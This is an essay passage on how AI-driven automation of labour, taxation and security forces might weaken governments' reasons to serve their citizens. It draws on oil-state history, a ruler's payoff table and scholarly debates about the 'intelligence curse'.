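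The historical record covers only part of the change from human contributions to AI. Better weapons helped autocrats survive uprisings but did not protect them from coups, because soldiers still operated the weapons. Bahrain's rulers recruited foreigners as guards, but those guards could also have refused orders. Fully automated forces would replace soldiers and guards, the one group that every ruler so far has had to keep loyal.

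A ruler would still depend on the engineers who maintain and update the machines, and perhaps on the company that built them. The ruler would also need the AI to follow orders, a condition Kulveit and colleagues state explicitly. In Ukraine, drones have not yet replaced infantry.

Readers of a forum post, *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, disagreed about whether robots could control a hostile population. One argued that insurgents could always disrupt the mines and factories the robots protect, so a government would still need most people to accept its rule unless it was prepared to kill or expel everyone in the area. Von Knebel points out that autonomous weapons may also become cheap enough for rebels, in which case rulers would still have reason to fear rebellion.

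Replacing officials could help citizens as well as harm them. Kulveit and colleagues value officials' discretion in applying the law, but local officials in the American South used that discretion to keep Black citizens from voting and Black veterans from getting loans. An automated registrar would have enforced the law more faithfully, whether or not the law was fair.

### How far AI resembles oil

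Drago and Laine expect AI to be a stronger version of the resource curse, partly because AI can't run out. They think an oil state has some reason to train its people for when the oil runs out, as Saudi Arabia is trying to do, while a state funded by AI would not. This difference probably matters less than they suggest. Oman's oil reserves were always modest, but its rulers built schools only after a rebellion.

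Ownership is a bigger difference, because governments control most of the world's oil while private firms own the leading AI systems. Oil seems to have helped autocrats survive only after governments took control of it from foreign companies. If the change in control was the reason, AI profits would strengthen rulers only after governments had taxed them heavily or nationalised the firms.

AI companies may also be hard to tax. Oil fields can't move, but *Position* notes that AI companies can transfer ownership of their digital assets to low-tax countries. In early modern Europe, rulers had to offer the most influence to people with movable wealth. A government funded by AI profits might therefore become very responsive to AI companies and their shareholders. That would fit the dependence thesis but would not help most citizens.

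Most countries would buy AI from abroad and earn little from selling it. Their governments would lose taxes on wages and gain little from taxes on AI profits, leaving them short of money, like the provincial government in Kananga. Growiec and colleagues note that inequality within a country would be the same whether foreigners or self-governing AI systems took the profits.

It is also uncertain how much rent AI will produce, because competition could push its price close to its cost. Growiec and colleagues expect most income to go to whatever grows most slowly, which they think will be computer chips and robots.

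AI is also arriving in countries that are already democracies, where oil discoveries have done little political harm. Drago and Laine cite a similar finding and conclude that a country probably has to be democratic to escape the intelligence curse. However, Norway's government kept taxing its citizens after the oil money arrived. AI could give governments a new source of income while also taking away the tax revenue they get from citizens, and no oil-rich democracy has experienced both at once.

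### When people contribute almost nothing

Under the earlier decision rule, a ruler neglects a population whose contribution, V, is close to zero. The table keeps the rule's original costs of 25 for concessions and 10 for coercion, and adds three other reasons a ruler might care about people:

| Case with V = 0 | Concede | Coerce | Neglect | Best for the ruler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No other reason | −25 | −10 | 0 | Neglect |
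| Voters would punish anything but concessions, at an expected cost of 50 | −25 | −60 | −50 | Concede |
| A revolt has an expected cost of 50, and police can prevent it | −25 | −10 | −50 | Coerce |
| The ruler values people's welfare at 30 | 5 | −10 | 0 | Concede |

Greater wealth alone would not change the outcome in the first row. Even if concessions cost only 5, neglect would still cost less. But the ruler would then need much less reason to concede, and valuing people's welfare at only 10 would be enough.

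A ruler's fear of revolt is the least reliable protection for citizens, because AI could make revolts less likely to succeed and cheaper to prevent. If surveillance cut the ruler's expected loss from a revolt from 50 to 5, the ruler would ignore the danger.

People who contribute nothing could face worse than neglect, because they may still own something the ruler wants. In his 80,000 Hours interview, Duvenaud suggests that people could live in comfort for a long time, until the machine economy runs short of land or energy. Leaving an acre to one family might then look like a waste. He thinks governments may also crack down sooner, because millions of people without jobs would have time to block roads and organise protests.

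The first of these dangers has a close historical parallel. In the 1830s the United States expelled tens of thousands of Cherokee, Creek and other Native people from the Southeast. White settlers wanted their land for cotton, and planters could use enslaved labor to work it.

### Votes, wealth and slow institutions

The best reply to these forecasts is that an unemployed person's vote counts as much as an engineer's, so elections can give governments a reason to serve people they don't need. In Brazil, for example, states spent more on health care after voting machines helped more poor people cast valid ballots.

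Duvenaud replies that competition between states would limit what any party could do in office, just as voters never got a referendum on building nuclear weapons. He also expects politics to become harsher if everyone lives on a basic income from the state, because each group could gain only at another's expense. He concedes that this argument fails if people can persuade the government to make the total larger. Pensions suggest that he may be too pessimistic, since younger voters support them partly because they expect to receive one. A basic income that everyone received at once could have even wider support. But a large working population pays for today's pensions, while a basic income would depend on AI companies and the state.

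Another reply is that a far richer state could afford to be generous. If output per person grew tenfold, the government could give everyone today's average income using a tenth of total output, less than a third of the share that OECD countries now collect in tax. The costs Britain accepted to end slavery suggest that voters can sometimes be generous to people they don't need. Duvenaud himself says that keeping humans alive may be very cheap.

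Drago and Laine answer that neither greed nor rivalry between states has a natural limit, and that nobody should rely on an arrangement that gives them no power. Kulveit and colleagues add that demand from AI could raise the price of land and energy, so today's income might buy much less.

Growiec and colleagues prefer to give people a share of capital, or a basic income funded by taxes on it, because they expect capital to eventually receive nearly all income. Under today's pattern of ownership, very few people would benefit from that shift. Ownership of American public stock has a Gini coefficient above 0.9, on a scale where 0 means perfect equality and 1 means that one person has everything. Shares would give people an income that doesn't depend on each year's budget, but people would still need a government willing to protect their property. The model shows which policies would reduce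 inequality, but it doesn't explain why a government that didn't need its people would adopt them.

Institutions may also change slowly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that the speed of AI's effects will depend more on human and organizational change than on AI's capabilities. If they are right, people may keep their jobs for longer than the forecasts assume, and voters will have time to demand protections. Rights can also survive through inertia, as the right to vote did after conscription ended. Drago and Laine accept that inertia is strong but think incentives will outweigh it in the long run. Rights can also be lost sooner, as they were for Kuwaitis and Black southerners.

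Drago and Laine also consider whether people could win welfare by threatening to revolt, as happened in Oman, and give three reasons why such welfare would not last. The ruler would still have no economic reason to serve people, could return to repression once the danger had passed, and could use AI surveillance and drones to stop future revolts.

Oman's history counts against the second reason, because the government kept expanding health care and schooling long after the rebellion ended. The third reason has better support, since autocrats with modern weapons have been better able to survive uprisings. If AI continues that trend, future rulers may never face a rebellion serious enough to make them start building schools.

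### Losing every kind of dependence at once

Past governments that stopped needing people in one role still needed them, or their relatives, in another. AI might end all these needs together. Suppose a government has three separate reasons to serve its people, and each has a 30 percent chance of disappearing within a generation. The chance of losing all three is 2.7 percent if the losses are independent, but it could be as high as 30 percent if one technology would cause them all.

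The historical record gives some support to forecasts that governments will repress people more easily as weapons improve, and that some autocrats will last longer on income that doesn't come from taxpayers. It contains almost no evidence about security forces that can't mutiny, laws that only AI can understand, or a democracy in which hardly anyone works. Historians and economists have also never observed a state that no longer needed taxpayers, workers, soldiers or guards, so their estimates can't show whether the effects of losing each need would add up, or whether people would be safe until the last need disappeared.
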